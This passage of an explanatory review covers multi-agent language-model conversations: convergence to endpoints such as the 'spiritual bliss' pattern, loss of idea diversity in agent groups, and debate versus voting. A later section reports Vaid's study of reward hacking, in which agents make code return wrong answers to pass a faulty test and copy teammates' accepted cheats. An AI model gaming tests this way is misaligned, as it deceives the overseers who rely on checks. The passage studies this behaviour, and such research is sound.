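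Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score, which divides the average squared distance between one model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own messages. The score exceeds 1 for every model, and they take this to mean that the regions are separate. But it would exceed 1 even if the regions overlapped completely. If two models had the same range of final messages, each with a spread of 1, the average squared distance between their messages would be 1 + 1 = 2, and so would the score. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Their plots of the debates, together with Kong and colleagues' classifier, are better evidence that models have their own endpoints.

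When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 24 percent closer together than when each had debated its own copy. The figure ranged from 68 percent closer, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, to 1 percent further apart, for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved along the line from its own usual endpoint (0) to its partner's (1). GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, averaging 0.67, and Claude Haiku the least, averaging 0.27.

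Claude Haiku influenced what its partners wrote. It often commented on the conversation itself, nearly three times as much as the next model, and its partners began to do the same. The models also moved off the line between their endpoints by about 0.8 of its length. A mixed pair may end up somewhere that neither model would reach with a copy of itself, although some of this movement is ordinary variation between final messages.

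Because the topics have been subtracted out, these results mostly concern how the agents debate, such as how often an agent agrees, flatters its partner or reflects on the discussion. A fixed style is a sign of narrowing, but two agents can slip into one and still come up with new arguments.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known endpoint is what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Ko and Geiping recount that Anthropic reported it in 2025, in more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. The agents began with philosophical questions, moved on to thanking each other and finished with symbols and a very small vocabulary.

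One suggested but unconfirmed explanation is that each agent replies a little more effusively than its partner did. If every message were 5 percent more effusive than the one before, the sixtieth would be about 18 times as effusive as the first.

The pattern also appears in models from companies other than Anthropic. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) paired each of seven models with a copy of itself for five conversations of 60 messages each. The instruction offered "complete freedom to explore any topic, idea, or direction that calls to you". Another language model then placed each conversation on a six-phase scale, where the last two phases count as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1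 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

The endings that the study reproduces are very different from one another:

- Two copies of Gemini exchanged the single word "Presence".
- Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a peaceful silence and declared the conversation complete.
- Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth about a weaver and then discussed how to format it as a PDF.
- Two copies of Grok invented a lawsuit over a flood and followed it through one appeal after another, starting each message with nearly the same words.

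The Grok conversation shows a weakness in the scale, which measures only progress towards bliss. The judge put the conversation in phase 1, "initialization", even though it had settled into a routine of its own. A conversation can become repetitive without becoming spiritual, so a low phase doesn't mean that it stayed open and varied.

How a conversation begins also matters. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues started three DeepSeek conversations with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!", none reached spiritual bliss. Neither did two in which the agents played tax accountants, one of them dishonest. The model was the same in all these cases, so the bliss endpoint depends on the situation as well as the model. The standard instruction, which tells two AI agents to engage "authentically" and pursue whatever emerges, may already push them towards introspection.

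The agents also couldn't end the conversation. People stop talking after they say goodbye, but the program kept prompting the agents until there were 60 messages. Some of the symbols and silences at the end may have appeared because the conversation was over and the models still had to reply. The same could be true of Kong and colleagues' agents, which had to continue for 1,000 rounds with nothing to accomplish.

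The four models that reach bliss share a general kind of ending, but they don't converge completely either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that each model's final messages still formed their own cluster, although some clusters overlapped.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing experiments can't tell us whether agents stop having ideas because nothing new comes in, because they have no purpose, or because any small group would do the same. A better experiment would give every group the same open question, such as how a library could get overdue books back, and vary what enters the conversation:

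| Group | What it receives every 30 rounds |
|---|---|
| Three agents | Nothing |
| Three agents | A new document about the subject, which also goes into their memories |
| Three agents | An equally long extract from their own earlier conversation, which also goes into their memories |
| Three people in a private chat | Nothing |

The third group is needed because even an interruption that contains no information might revive a conversation. All the groups should be able to stop when they have nothing to add, and the number of rounds they choose to continue would also be a result.

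Readers who don't know which group wrote each proposal would sort the proposals into distinct ideas and discard those that make no sense. The main result would be the running total of distinct, sensible ideas for a given amount of text. This total keeps rising as long as a group has new ideas, even if the conversation gets no further from its start, and synonyms and gibberish don't inflate it as they would a vocabulary count.

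Researchers would also have to do many more runs. In the test of the blacklist prompt with GPT-4-mini, the standard error was 0.043 with three runs per condition. With 30 runs per condition it would be about 0.014, small enough to detect the gain of 0.089 easily if it is real.

If the total levels off for the agents that receive nothing and for those that receive their own words, but keeps rising for those that receive new documents, the closed loop is the cause. If it levels off equally early for all three groups of agents, new information isn't enough to prevent this, and the cause must lie in the models or in how they interact. If the three people run out of ideas as quickly as the agents do, agents have no special problem, and Reddit was the wrong comparison. Researchers could test the copying mechanism in the same experiment by running some groups on an open model with its induction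 heads disabled, provided the model can still hold a sensible conversation without them.

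## Does the narrowing come from the models or from how the group is organized?

The narrowing probably comes from both. Models tend to start from similar ideas, and the organization of a group affects how many of those similarities reach the final output. The main evidence that organization matters is an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who rearranged groups while mostly keeping the model the same. Kong and colleagues found that conversations level off in groups of every size they tried, which points to the model instead.

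### The proposal-writing experiment

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, groups of agents wrote over 10,000 research proposals on 20 AI topics, such as reinforcement learning and robotics. Most groups had three agents running on DeepSeek-V3. The agents discussed a topic for four rounds, and in the fifth round one of them wrote a proposal based on the discussion. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic in each setting. The Vendi score (the effective number of distinct texts) therefore measures diversity across proposals from groups that had no contact with each other.

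The researchers compared five kinds of group whose agents had different personas (characters described in the prompt). DeepSeek-V3 also rated 60 proposals from each kind of group on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Group | Vendi score, all topics pooled | Vendi score within a topic | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three first-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
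| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| A senior, a mid-career and a junior researcher | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Three senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The fourth row has two within-topic scores because the paper's figures conflict. Several analyses give 3.09, but another implies about 1.66, which is also the score of a group running on a different model, GPT-5.1. A labelling error seems likely.

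The students' proposals were the most varied and the interdisciplinary experts' the least, but the model judging them rated the experts' proposals highest for overall quality and the students' lowest. It also rated the experts' proposals as more novel and less practical. It scored each proposal separately, so its ratings don't reflect how similar the experts' proposals were to each other. The same model had written the proposals, so its ratings are weak evidence of quality.

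The prompts explain the interdisciplinary groups' low score more simply than deference among experts does. They put a biologist and a medical researcher in every group, whatever the topic, and told the writer to combine ideas from both fields with AI. "Clinical", "biological" and "multi-scale" were among the most common words in the proposals' titles. A proposal about optimization and one about robotics will look alike if both have to involve medicine.

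The scores support this explanation. When each topic has the same number of proposals, the pooled Vendi score is the geometric mean of the within-topic scores multiplied by a factor for how distinct the topics are from one another. Approximating the geometric mean with the paper's ordinary averages gives a factor of 8.08/2.76 ≈ 2.9 for the students and 4.65/2.20 ≈ 2.1 for the experts. The students' pooled score is 74 percent higher than the experts', but their within-topic score is only 25 percent higher. More than half of the gap in pooled scores (on a logarithmic scale) therefore comes from the experts' proposals on different topics resembling each other more than the students' do.

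### Seniority and leadership

Senior personas don't narrow a group by themselves. In a control experiment, Chen and colleagues had three agents talk as equals and changed only their seniority and the tone of their instructions. Senior groups averaged a within-topic score of 3.02 and junior groups 2.89, a small but statistically significant difference in the seniors' favour. Whether the prompt gave directions or encouraged free exploration made no clear difference.

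Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces diversity only when combined with hierarchy. The cleanest test of hierarchy compared leader-led groups with groups of senior agents without separate roles, at three temperatures (the setting that controls randomness). The leader-led groups scored 2.79 at both the lowest and highest temperatures, while the other groups scored 3.39 and 3.45. However, the pooled scores in the table rank the leader-led groups higher, so the effect of a leader may depend on whether we measure it within topics or across them.

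The transcripts show how a leader can narrow a discussion. In a session on neuroscience, the leader asked one collaborator to cover brain imaging and the other to cover its limitations and ethics. Neither suggested another direction, and the final proposal was about brain imaging for memory and decision-making disorders. In about 61 percent of leader-led sessions, collaborators opened with deferential phrases such as "Building on", while phrases that signalled disagreement appeared in fewer than 1 percent. Collaborators wrote 337 words per session in total, compared with 1,203 for the students, so they had less opportunity to change the subject.

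But following a leader explains only why a single session stays on one subject. The score compares 50 sessions, each with its own leader. Suppose each leader picks one of ten unrelated directions and the collaborators always follow. If the leaders pick each direction equally often, the pool of ideas has a Vendi score of 10. If 80 percent pick the same direction and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the score is about 2.6. The collaborators follow their leaders equally in both cases, so a hierarchy narrows the pool only if the leaders tend to pick the same directions, as they may well do when they all run on the same model.

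### Larger groups

Adding agents made little difference. The average within-topic score rose about 7 percent, from 3.09 to 3.32, as groups grew from three to seven agents. It increased in 17 of the 20 topics. Topics with more varied proposals at the start didn't gain more than the others, so Chen and colleagues reject the explanation that there were no more ideas to find on the narrower topics.

They also divide the score by the number of agents, which gives 1.03 for groups of three and 0.47 for groups of seven. The larger divisor accounts for the whole drop, since the ratio would fall to 0.44 if the score didn't change. Each session produces one proposal however many agents take part, and each score comes from 50 proposals, so we have no reason to expect seven agents per session to make those proposals more than twice as varied. The lower ratio shows that adding agents is an inefficient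 way to gain variety, not that larger groups narrow more.

### Who can read whose ideas

If talking to each other makes agents more alike, they should do better when they write privately first. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing two arrangements. In one, all three agents saw the whole conversation and spoke in turn. In the other, they first wrote down ideas without seeing each other's, as in the nominal group technique.

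| Agents | Everyone sees everything | Private writing first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior personas | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, student personas | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, interdisciplinary personas | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Private writing lowered the within-topic score for the senior personas in all 20 topics and made no clear difference for the students. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that private writing consistently increases diversity. That conclusion rests partly on diversity within a discussion, which started highest with private writing. Private writing also scored higher than the experiment's default discussion format with GPT-5.1, which scored only 1.66.

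These results also complicate the claim that juniors are more creative. When everyone could see everything, seniors scored 40 percent higher than students.

One possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that agents who write privately begin with the ideas their model is most likely to produce, and these are much the same in every session. In an open discussion, small differences between early remarks can lead each session toward different ideas. Discussion would then make agents within a session more alike but increase the differences between sessions.

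A third arrangement split the agents into random subgroups each round, and only members of the same subgroup saw each other's messages. Subgroups kept producing more critical replies later in the discussion, according to a language model's ratings of each reply. But a critical reply isn't necessarily a new idea, and with one model, o1-mini, subgroups appeared to reduce diversity.

Partial contact helped in the 2024 experiments by Nisioti and colleagues with the item-combining game *Little Alchemy 2*, but only when the researchers imposed perfect copying. The game has 720 items, and the players' only goal was to discover as many as possible. The six agents in a group had identical weights, so their behavior differed only because of their histories of play and random choices.

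Those agents explored poorly. A single agent did about as well as a program that combined items at random, and it struggled when it had to make several intermediate items to reach a target. The study is therefore better evidence about how to organize a search than about what current models can invent.

Separating agents also helps less if they tend to make the same choice independently. Suppose a group must explore two lines of research and each separate unit follows only one. A fully connected group acts as one unit, so it always misses a line. If three separate pairs choose at random, the chance that they cover both lines is 1 − 2 × 0.5³, or 75 percent. If the model they share picks one of the lines 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³, or 27 percent.

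### From one agent to ten in free conversation

Kong and colleagues varied the number of agents in conversations without a topic. In the smallest setup, a single agent read its own output for 200 rounds, with a prompt that mentioned no other agents. Its text levelled off too, so contact between agents can't be the only cause.

The average distance from the start was 0.05 higher for a single DeepSeek-V3 agent than for a group of three, and 0.004 to 0.07 lower for single agents of the three other models. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences between groups of five and groups of three. Groups of ten showed no clear change either, but they ran for only 30 rounds, with two runs per model. Larger groups used more words but did not reliably cover a wider range of meanings.

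Comparing separate runs gives a different result. With Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, runs by a single agent ended significantly closer together than runs by groups of three, by 0.28 and 0.12 respectively. For these models, talking to other agents seems to have made separate runs more different, as expected from the explanation above. The pattern isn't general, since the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was in the opposite direction and Phi-4's runs were closer together with five agents than with three. Each estimate is based on three runs.

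### Mixing models from different companies

In free conversation, groups that mixed different models did no better than groups of one model, although they should have if contact between copies of the same model causes the narrowing. When Kong and colleagues put GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in one group, the distance from the start changed by −0.011, with a standard error of 0.023, so an average gain of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. Separate runs of the mixed group also ended closer together than runs of single-model groups. The researchers call the comparison exploratory because they used pooled results from single-model groups rather than strictly matched ones. It also covers only three runs with one combination of models.

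Chen and colleagues got much better results with groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With student personas, the within-topic score rose from 2.76 to 3.40. Mixed groups were ahead in 19 of the 20 topics. According to the prompts, the first participant writes the proposal, and the first participant was always DeepSeek-V3, so the gain probably isn't just a result of three different writing styles.

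A smaller test on five topics suggests that the benefit depends on organization:

| Group | DeepSeek-V3 only | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary experts | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 2.29 | 2.62 |
| Students | 2.76 | 2.64 |

The gain for leader-led groups could be due to chance. Models were assigned to fixed positions, so the same model presumably led every session, which would limit how much the pool could widen. The mixed groups here produced only 25 proposals per topic, compared with 50 for the single-model groups. Smaller sets tend to have lower Vendi scores, so this table probably understates the benefit of mixing. That may be why the students' lack of improvement seems to contradict the larger test.

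Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that organization causes the loss of diversity. But when they changed the models and kept the organization the same, the interdisciplinary groups' score rose by a third. This fits better with a joint cause, in which some arrangements depend more than others on members having different starting ideas. The experiment also had no all-GPT-4o or all-Claude groups. If all-Claude groups would also have scored 3.40, the benefit came from adding a better model, not from mixing models.

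Mixing models can help only if the models differ. Chen and colleagues argue that they don't, citing *Artificial Hivemind* and a 2025 paper by Wenger and Kenett on creative homogeneity across models, which they say both show that models converge on identical ranges of meaning. "Identical" is too strong, given Schaeffer and colleagues' criticisms of *Artificial Hivemind* and the success of the mixed groups.

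Conversations don't erase the differences either, since Kong and colleagues' classifier could still tell their models apart after 1,000 rounds. However, a model's favourite phrases might be enough to identify it, so two models could be easy to tell apart and still propose the same experiment.

### How both findings can hold

The two main studies look at different stretches of conversation. Sessions in the proposal-writing experiment last only five rounds, while Kong and colleagues treat the first ten rounds as their starting point. The five-round sessions therefore end before a conversation would have time to level off. Even so, Chen and colleagues saw the average position of a group's ideas move less between rounds as a session went on, which resembles the slowdown in the longer conversations.

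They also saw ideas within a session spread out, which can happen while the overall pool contracts. If we measure spread in squared distances, and all sessions are the same size, then

total spread = average spread within sessions + spread between the sessions' averages.

Suppose that during the discussions the spread within sessions rises from 0.10 to 0.15, while the spread between sessions falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The total spread then falls from 0.30 to 0.23, even though someone watching any one session would see its spread grow by half.

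Some of the conflict remains, because Kong and colleagues also compared separate runs and found that mixing models made output more alike, whereas mixing models made the proposals more varied. The difference may be due to the task, since a research topic gives models with different knowledge something specific to disagree about and an "infinite space" does not. It may also be due to the measure, because averaging ten rounds of talk from three models blends their contributions. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same mixed groups do both tasks and scoring the individual messages in each.

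### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a group with independent samples from one model at an equal token budget. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether discussion reduces variety, increases it, or only uses more tokens. The single agent in Kong and colleagues' study builds on its own output, and the lone player in *Little Alchemy 2* has its earlier attempts listed in its prompt, so neither provides independent samples. Chen and colleagues did study proposals by single models, but they didn't compare them with the groups' proposals at an equal token budget.

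The comparison would be easy to run. The students' discussions averaged about 1,200 words. If a proposal takes 400 words, a discussion and the proposal it produces use as much text as four proposals written independently, so 50 sessions should be compared with 200 independent proposals. Each independent proposal would start from an empty conversation, with the same topic and access to the same literature. Counting the text agents read as well as the text they write would allow even more independent proposals, because agents in a discussion also have to reread the earlier messages.

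Researchers would then need to compare the groups' 50 proposals with 50 drawn at random from the 200 independent ones, to see whether discussion makes a typical set more or less varied. They would also need to compare the groups' 50 with all 200, to see which method finds more distinct ideas with the same resources. Experts who don't know which method produced each proposal should judge quality, since discussion could still be worthwhile if it produces fewer but better proposals.

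Running this test with several models and several kinds of group would also show whether the narrowing comes from the models or from how the group is organized. If a model's independent proposals are nearly as alike as those from its groups, the model is the main limit. If the independent proposals are much more varied, ideas that the model could have produced are being lost in discussion.

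## Does debate add information or only agreement?

On questions with known answers, researchers have compared agents that discuss each question with agents that answer separately and then vote. This is close to the comparison that is missing for research proposals. If discussion adds information, the agents that discuss should be right more often than the vote. If it adds only agreement, more agents will end up with the same answer, but that answer will be no more likely to be right.

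### The standard procedure

In a multi-agent debate, several agents, usually copies of one model, first answer a question independently. Each agent then receives the others' responses along with its own and answers again. After one or more such rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one. Yilun Du and colleagues popularized this procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and reported that it made answers more accurate. The natural explanation was that agents catch each other's mistakes.

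Part of debate's early advantage over voting may have come from how answers were scored. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods on grade-school math problems. When a program extracted the final answers from free text, as in the work by Du and colleagues, debate scored 75 percent and voting 67 percent. When the agents had to write their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 89 percent and voting 94 percent.

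### How much of the gain comes from voting

A debate ends in a vote, so its advantage over a single agent could come from the discussion, the vote, or both. Voting alone can help a lot. If five agents each have a two-thirds chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 79 percent of the time.

To separate the two sources, Choi and colleagues had groups of five agents vote on their first answers, before any debate. They compared the results with those from nine forms of debate, which differed in length and in who could read whose answers. The table shows average percent accuracy on seven sets of questions.

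| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Voting scored higher than debate on average, but Qwen's result depends on one set of 100 arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99 percent and the form of debate that did best overall scored 76. Without that set, voting and debate are about level for Qwen, while voting still leads by more than two points for Llama. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate differed by at most about 1.5 points on each of four sets. These results support the claim that voting explains most of the gain, but not the claim that debate is always worse.

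### Why the expected belief doesn't change

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model. An agent has a weight for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Whenever it receives an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

Suppose an agent has a weight of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It hears one equally reliable peer. With probability 2/3, the peer gives the right answer, the weights become 3 and 1, and the belief rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3, the peer gives the wrong answer, the weights become 2 and 2, and the belief falls to 1/2. The expected belief is

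2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3,

which is where it started.

The same thing happens with any number of peers. If the agent's weights add up to *S*, its belief in the right answer is *p*, and it hears *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, then its expected belief after the update is

(*pS* + *pn*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The result requires each agent to be as likely to be right as the average agent it listens to. This condition holds for identical agents that all see every answer, but it can fail if agents see only some of the answers.

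The average across debates stays the same, but individual debates drift away from it. The model resembles Pólya's urn, in which we repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. If an urn starts with two balls for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, the expected share of right balls stays at two thirds, but in the long run wrong balls become the majority in a quarter of such urns.

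Debate can cancel the benefit of voting. Five independent agents that are each right two thirds of the time produce a correct majority 79 percent of the time. If debate makes all five give the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the final vote is right only 67 percent of the time.

The data fit the model only partly. On four of the seven sets, the average accuracy of Qwen's agents changed by about a percentage point or less over five rounds. On formal logic, it fell from 49 to 40 percent. On arithmetic, single agents averaged 81 percent, but the average in the first round listed was 54 percent. If that round came after the first exchange, as the numbering suggests, reading other agents' answers lowered accuracy substantially.

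Agents often gave the right answer during debate. When Choi and colleagues locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, this raised Qwen's average score after three rounds of debate from 71 to 83 percent. The method requires knowing the answers in advance, so the answer key acts as a verifier.

### Varied starting answers and honest confidence

The theorem applies only to agents that fit its assumptions, and several studies have tried to improve debate by dropping one of those assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw ten answers from a model and start the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance of having at least one correct starting answer from 79 to 91 percent. The starting answers are no longer independent draws, but the agents still update in the same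 way.

The method can leave out right answers. Suppose six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways. Five random picks contain three right answers on average, while the most varied five contain only one. Under the counting model, that would lower the group's expected accuracy. Zhu and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that more distinct answers never reduce the chance of success.

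Their second change drops the assumption that every answer counts equally. They train agents to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matches how often they are right, and to take other agents' confidence into account. In the example above, suppose the peer's confidence gives a right answer a weight of 1.5 and a wrong one a weight of 0.5. The agent's belief then becomes 3.5/4.5 after a right answer or 2/3.5 after a wrong one, and its expected value rises from 0.667 to 0.709.

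This training also rewards right answers, so the agents may just have become better at the questions, whereas the vote used for comparison came from untrained agents. A fairer test compares two trained groups that both start with varied answers, only one of which learned to use confidence. The group that learned to use confidence scored about 2.0 points higher with Qwen and 1.3 points higher with Llama, averaged over eight listed test sets, so confidence seems to help a little.

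### Training agents to criticize

In the counting model, an agent ignores the quality of its peers' arguments. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) adds a term for the agent's own critique. If the critique favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's current belief does, the expected belief in that answer rises.

In critique training, a model solves a math problem several times, sees two of its solutions, usually with conflicting answers, and is rewarded for reaching the right answer. With ordinary training, debate by Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.6 points below voting on average. After critique training, it scored 4.9 points above. The same trained model was used for both debate and voting, so better problem-solving alone can't explain debate's lead.

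That average gives equal weight to four sets of very different sizes. The gain over voting was only 0.2 points on the largest set, which has 500 problems, and between 4.6 and 8.0 points on the three small sets of competition problems. Debate may help most with hard problems, but the estimates from the small sets are also less certain.

Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy on the competition problems rose in early rounds and later declined. They attribute the decline to agents making more of the same mistakes as they keep reading each other. Answers from *N* agents with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents' answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

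### When debate provably beats voting

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, replace counting with inference. Their agents use each other's responses to work out which interpretation of a question is correct. They prove that debate beats the initial vote under these main conditions:

- The correct interpretation makes both the question and the right answer more likely than any other interpretation does.
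- No agent rules out the correct interpretation from the start.
- Once we fix the interpretation, the agents' responses are independent.
- At least one starting response fits the correct interpretation best.

Debate can add information when agents infer each other's evidence from what they say. For example, two agents choose between two answers that initially seem equally likely, and each has independent evidence that points to the right one two thirds of the time. Before they talk, an agent's expected belief in the right answer is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.556. After they talk, its belief is 0.8 if both agents' evidence pointed to the right answer, 0.5 if only one's did, and 0.2 if neither's did, which gives an expected value of 0.6. A second conversation would add nothing, because each agent already knows which answer the other's evidence favors.

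A vote can also pool the agents' evidence. If agents are equally reliable, make independent mistakes and exchange only their answers, none of them can do better than siding with the majority. Debate can beat a vote only if the agents' messages contain something that the vote leaves out, such as a step in a proof that others can check.

One good response may also be outweighed by several wrong ones. Suppose each response favours one interpretation over another by two to one. If one response supports the correct interpretation and six support the wrong one, treating them as independent gives combined odds of 32 to 1 against the correct one. But the six may come from copies of one model repeating a single mistake, in which case the agents should count it only once. Hu and colleagues concede that independence may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases.

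The experiments had mixed results. Debate by seven agents scored higher than voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model tested, scored higher with debate in all six of its comparisons, but most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. On one set, nearly all groups were unanimous by the second round, with all seven agents either right or wrong.

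The table compares the four replies. The gains for Zhu and colleagues are averages over the eight listed test sets, two of which are subsets of another.

| Reply | Assumption it drops | Debate minus voting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Varied starting answers (Zhu and colleagues) | Starting answers are independent draws | +1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, +0.9 for Llama 3.1-8B |
| Confidence that tracks correctness (Zhu and colleagues) | Every answer counts equally | +1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, +2.2 for Llama 3.1-8B |
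| Training to criticize (Liu and colleagues) | Agents count answers without judging them | +1.7 to +4.9 for three models, compared with −0.6 to +0.8 after ordinary training |
| Inference about the question (Hu and colleagues) | Beliefs change by simple counting | −7.8 to +4.1 in 22 comparisons |

These comparisons favour debate because they don't use equal token budgets. Five agents that debate for one round write ten responses, while five that vote write five. The experiments also mostly used small models, so debate may work differently with current frontier models.

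Choi et al. and Hu et al. can both be right about their own models. Yoa, Sim et al. (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that debate neither helps nor hurts when agents are interchangeable, but helps when one agent has a correct answer that the others can recognize. Their system, in which one agent answers first and consults another only if it is unsure, used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

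### Persuasion without checking

Debate can help only if good arguments persuade agents more than bad ones do. The theory in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assumes that agents argue more persuasively for the correct answer. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a peer's reasoning influences an agent more than the peer's answer alone. But agents often change their answers before writing any reasoning of their own. When the researchers interrupted agents right after the agents read their peers' messages, many already gave the answer they would have given after the debate.

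*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) argues that if agents start with the same misconception, discussion can strengthen it. *On Bias Amplification and Resistance in Multi-Agent Based LLM-as-Judge* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when models judged other models' answers. After the first exchange, debate sharply increased the four biases studied, which included a preference for longer answers and a tendency to follow the majority.

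A split among independent judges is a useful sign that someone should check the answer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), which studied judgments of whether code was correct, argues that a single round of debate erases this disagreement.

### Echo effects without a right answer

Political and social questions often have no right answer, so researchers look at whether agents change their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions. With friendly instructions, 71 to 96 percent of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous speaker, depending on the group. With hostile instructions, 10 to 19 percent did. Yet in every type of group, agents' final choices matched their initial ones in more than 92 percent of comparisons.

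Agents can therefore express agreement without being persuaded. The stability of their answers isn't evidence of independent judgment either, because they could see their own initial answers and may have stayed consistent with them.

An echo chamber can also form without anyone changing a position. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform on which every user was an agent with a fixed persona, including a political identity. The agents could post, repost and follow one another. They mostly followed agents with similar politics, a few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan agents gained more influence.

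The researchers tried six interventions: showing posts in chronological order, reducing the visibility of dominant accounts, promoting posts from the other political side, promoting posts likely to build understanding across divides, hiding follower and repost counts, and hiding user biographies. The improvements were modest, and some interventions eased one problem but worsened another. For example, chronological order spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme posts. The agents may partly have been reproducing behaviour their model had learned from human social media, so the simulation doesn't show that agents without political personas would separate in this way.

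Hiding the counts tests whether visible popularity affects who gets attention, not whether a visible like changes an agent's stance. Experiments on cheating offer more direct evidence about the effects of signs of approval.

### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report tasks they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat by making its program return the wrong answer needed to pass the test. Exploiting a flawed check in this way is called reward hacking.

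Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

An agent may copy a cheat because it gains information about a method that works, or because the cheat was approved. Vaid separated the two explanations by changing only the label. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that saw them afterward still cheated.

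Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study how cheating spreads more widely. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent.

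Agents in these networks were randomly exposed only to the planted cheaters, not to other cheating neighbours, so copying may not explain the whole gap between 44 and 2 percent. The experiments with labels are stronger evidence of cause and effect. The spread of cheating also depended on the task. On a second problem, each network still contained a planted cheater, but no other agent cheated.

In smaller teams, 82 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if the cheat had no label. So a faulty verifier can make an echo effect worse, because agents treat its mistakes as approval.

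### Telling justified agreement from echo

Agreement is justified if agents reach it because of evidence or arguments that make the answer more likely to be right. We can't tell from the final transcript whether this happened, since an agent that follows the majority may still write a good explanation.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) offers a better test. Agents answer a question once and then answer again under one of three conditions: without seeing any peers, after seeing only peers' answers, or after seeing their reasoning too. The researchers count how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. Suppose 100 agents start out right, 100 start out wrong, and they see right and wrong peers equally often. The results might look like this:

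| Second attempt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Without peers | 10 | 10 |
| With peers' answers | 30 | 30 |
| With peers' answers and reasoning | 50 | 15 |

In this invented example, seeing other agents' answers makes agents change their minds more often but no more accurately, which is an echo effect. Seeing the reasoning produces a net gain of 35 right answers, so the arguments add information. If the reasoning had instead corrected 50 wrong answers and made 50 right answers wrong, it would have been more persuasive without improving accuracy.

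Balancing the peers matters because agents can become more accurate just by following the majority. If five agents all adopt the majority's first answer, each agent's accuracy can rise from 67 to 79 percent, even though the group has learned only what a vote would have shown. Researchers should therefore compare the group's final answer with its first vote.

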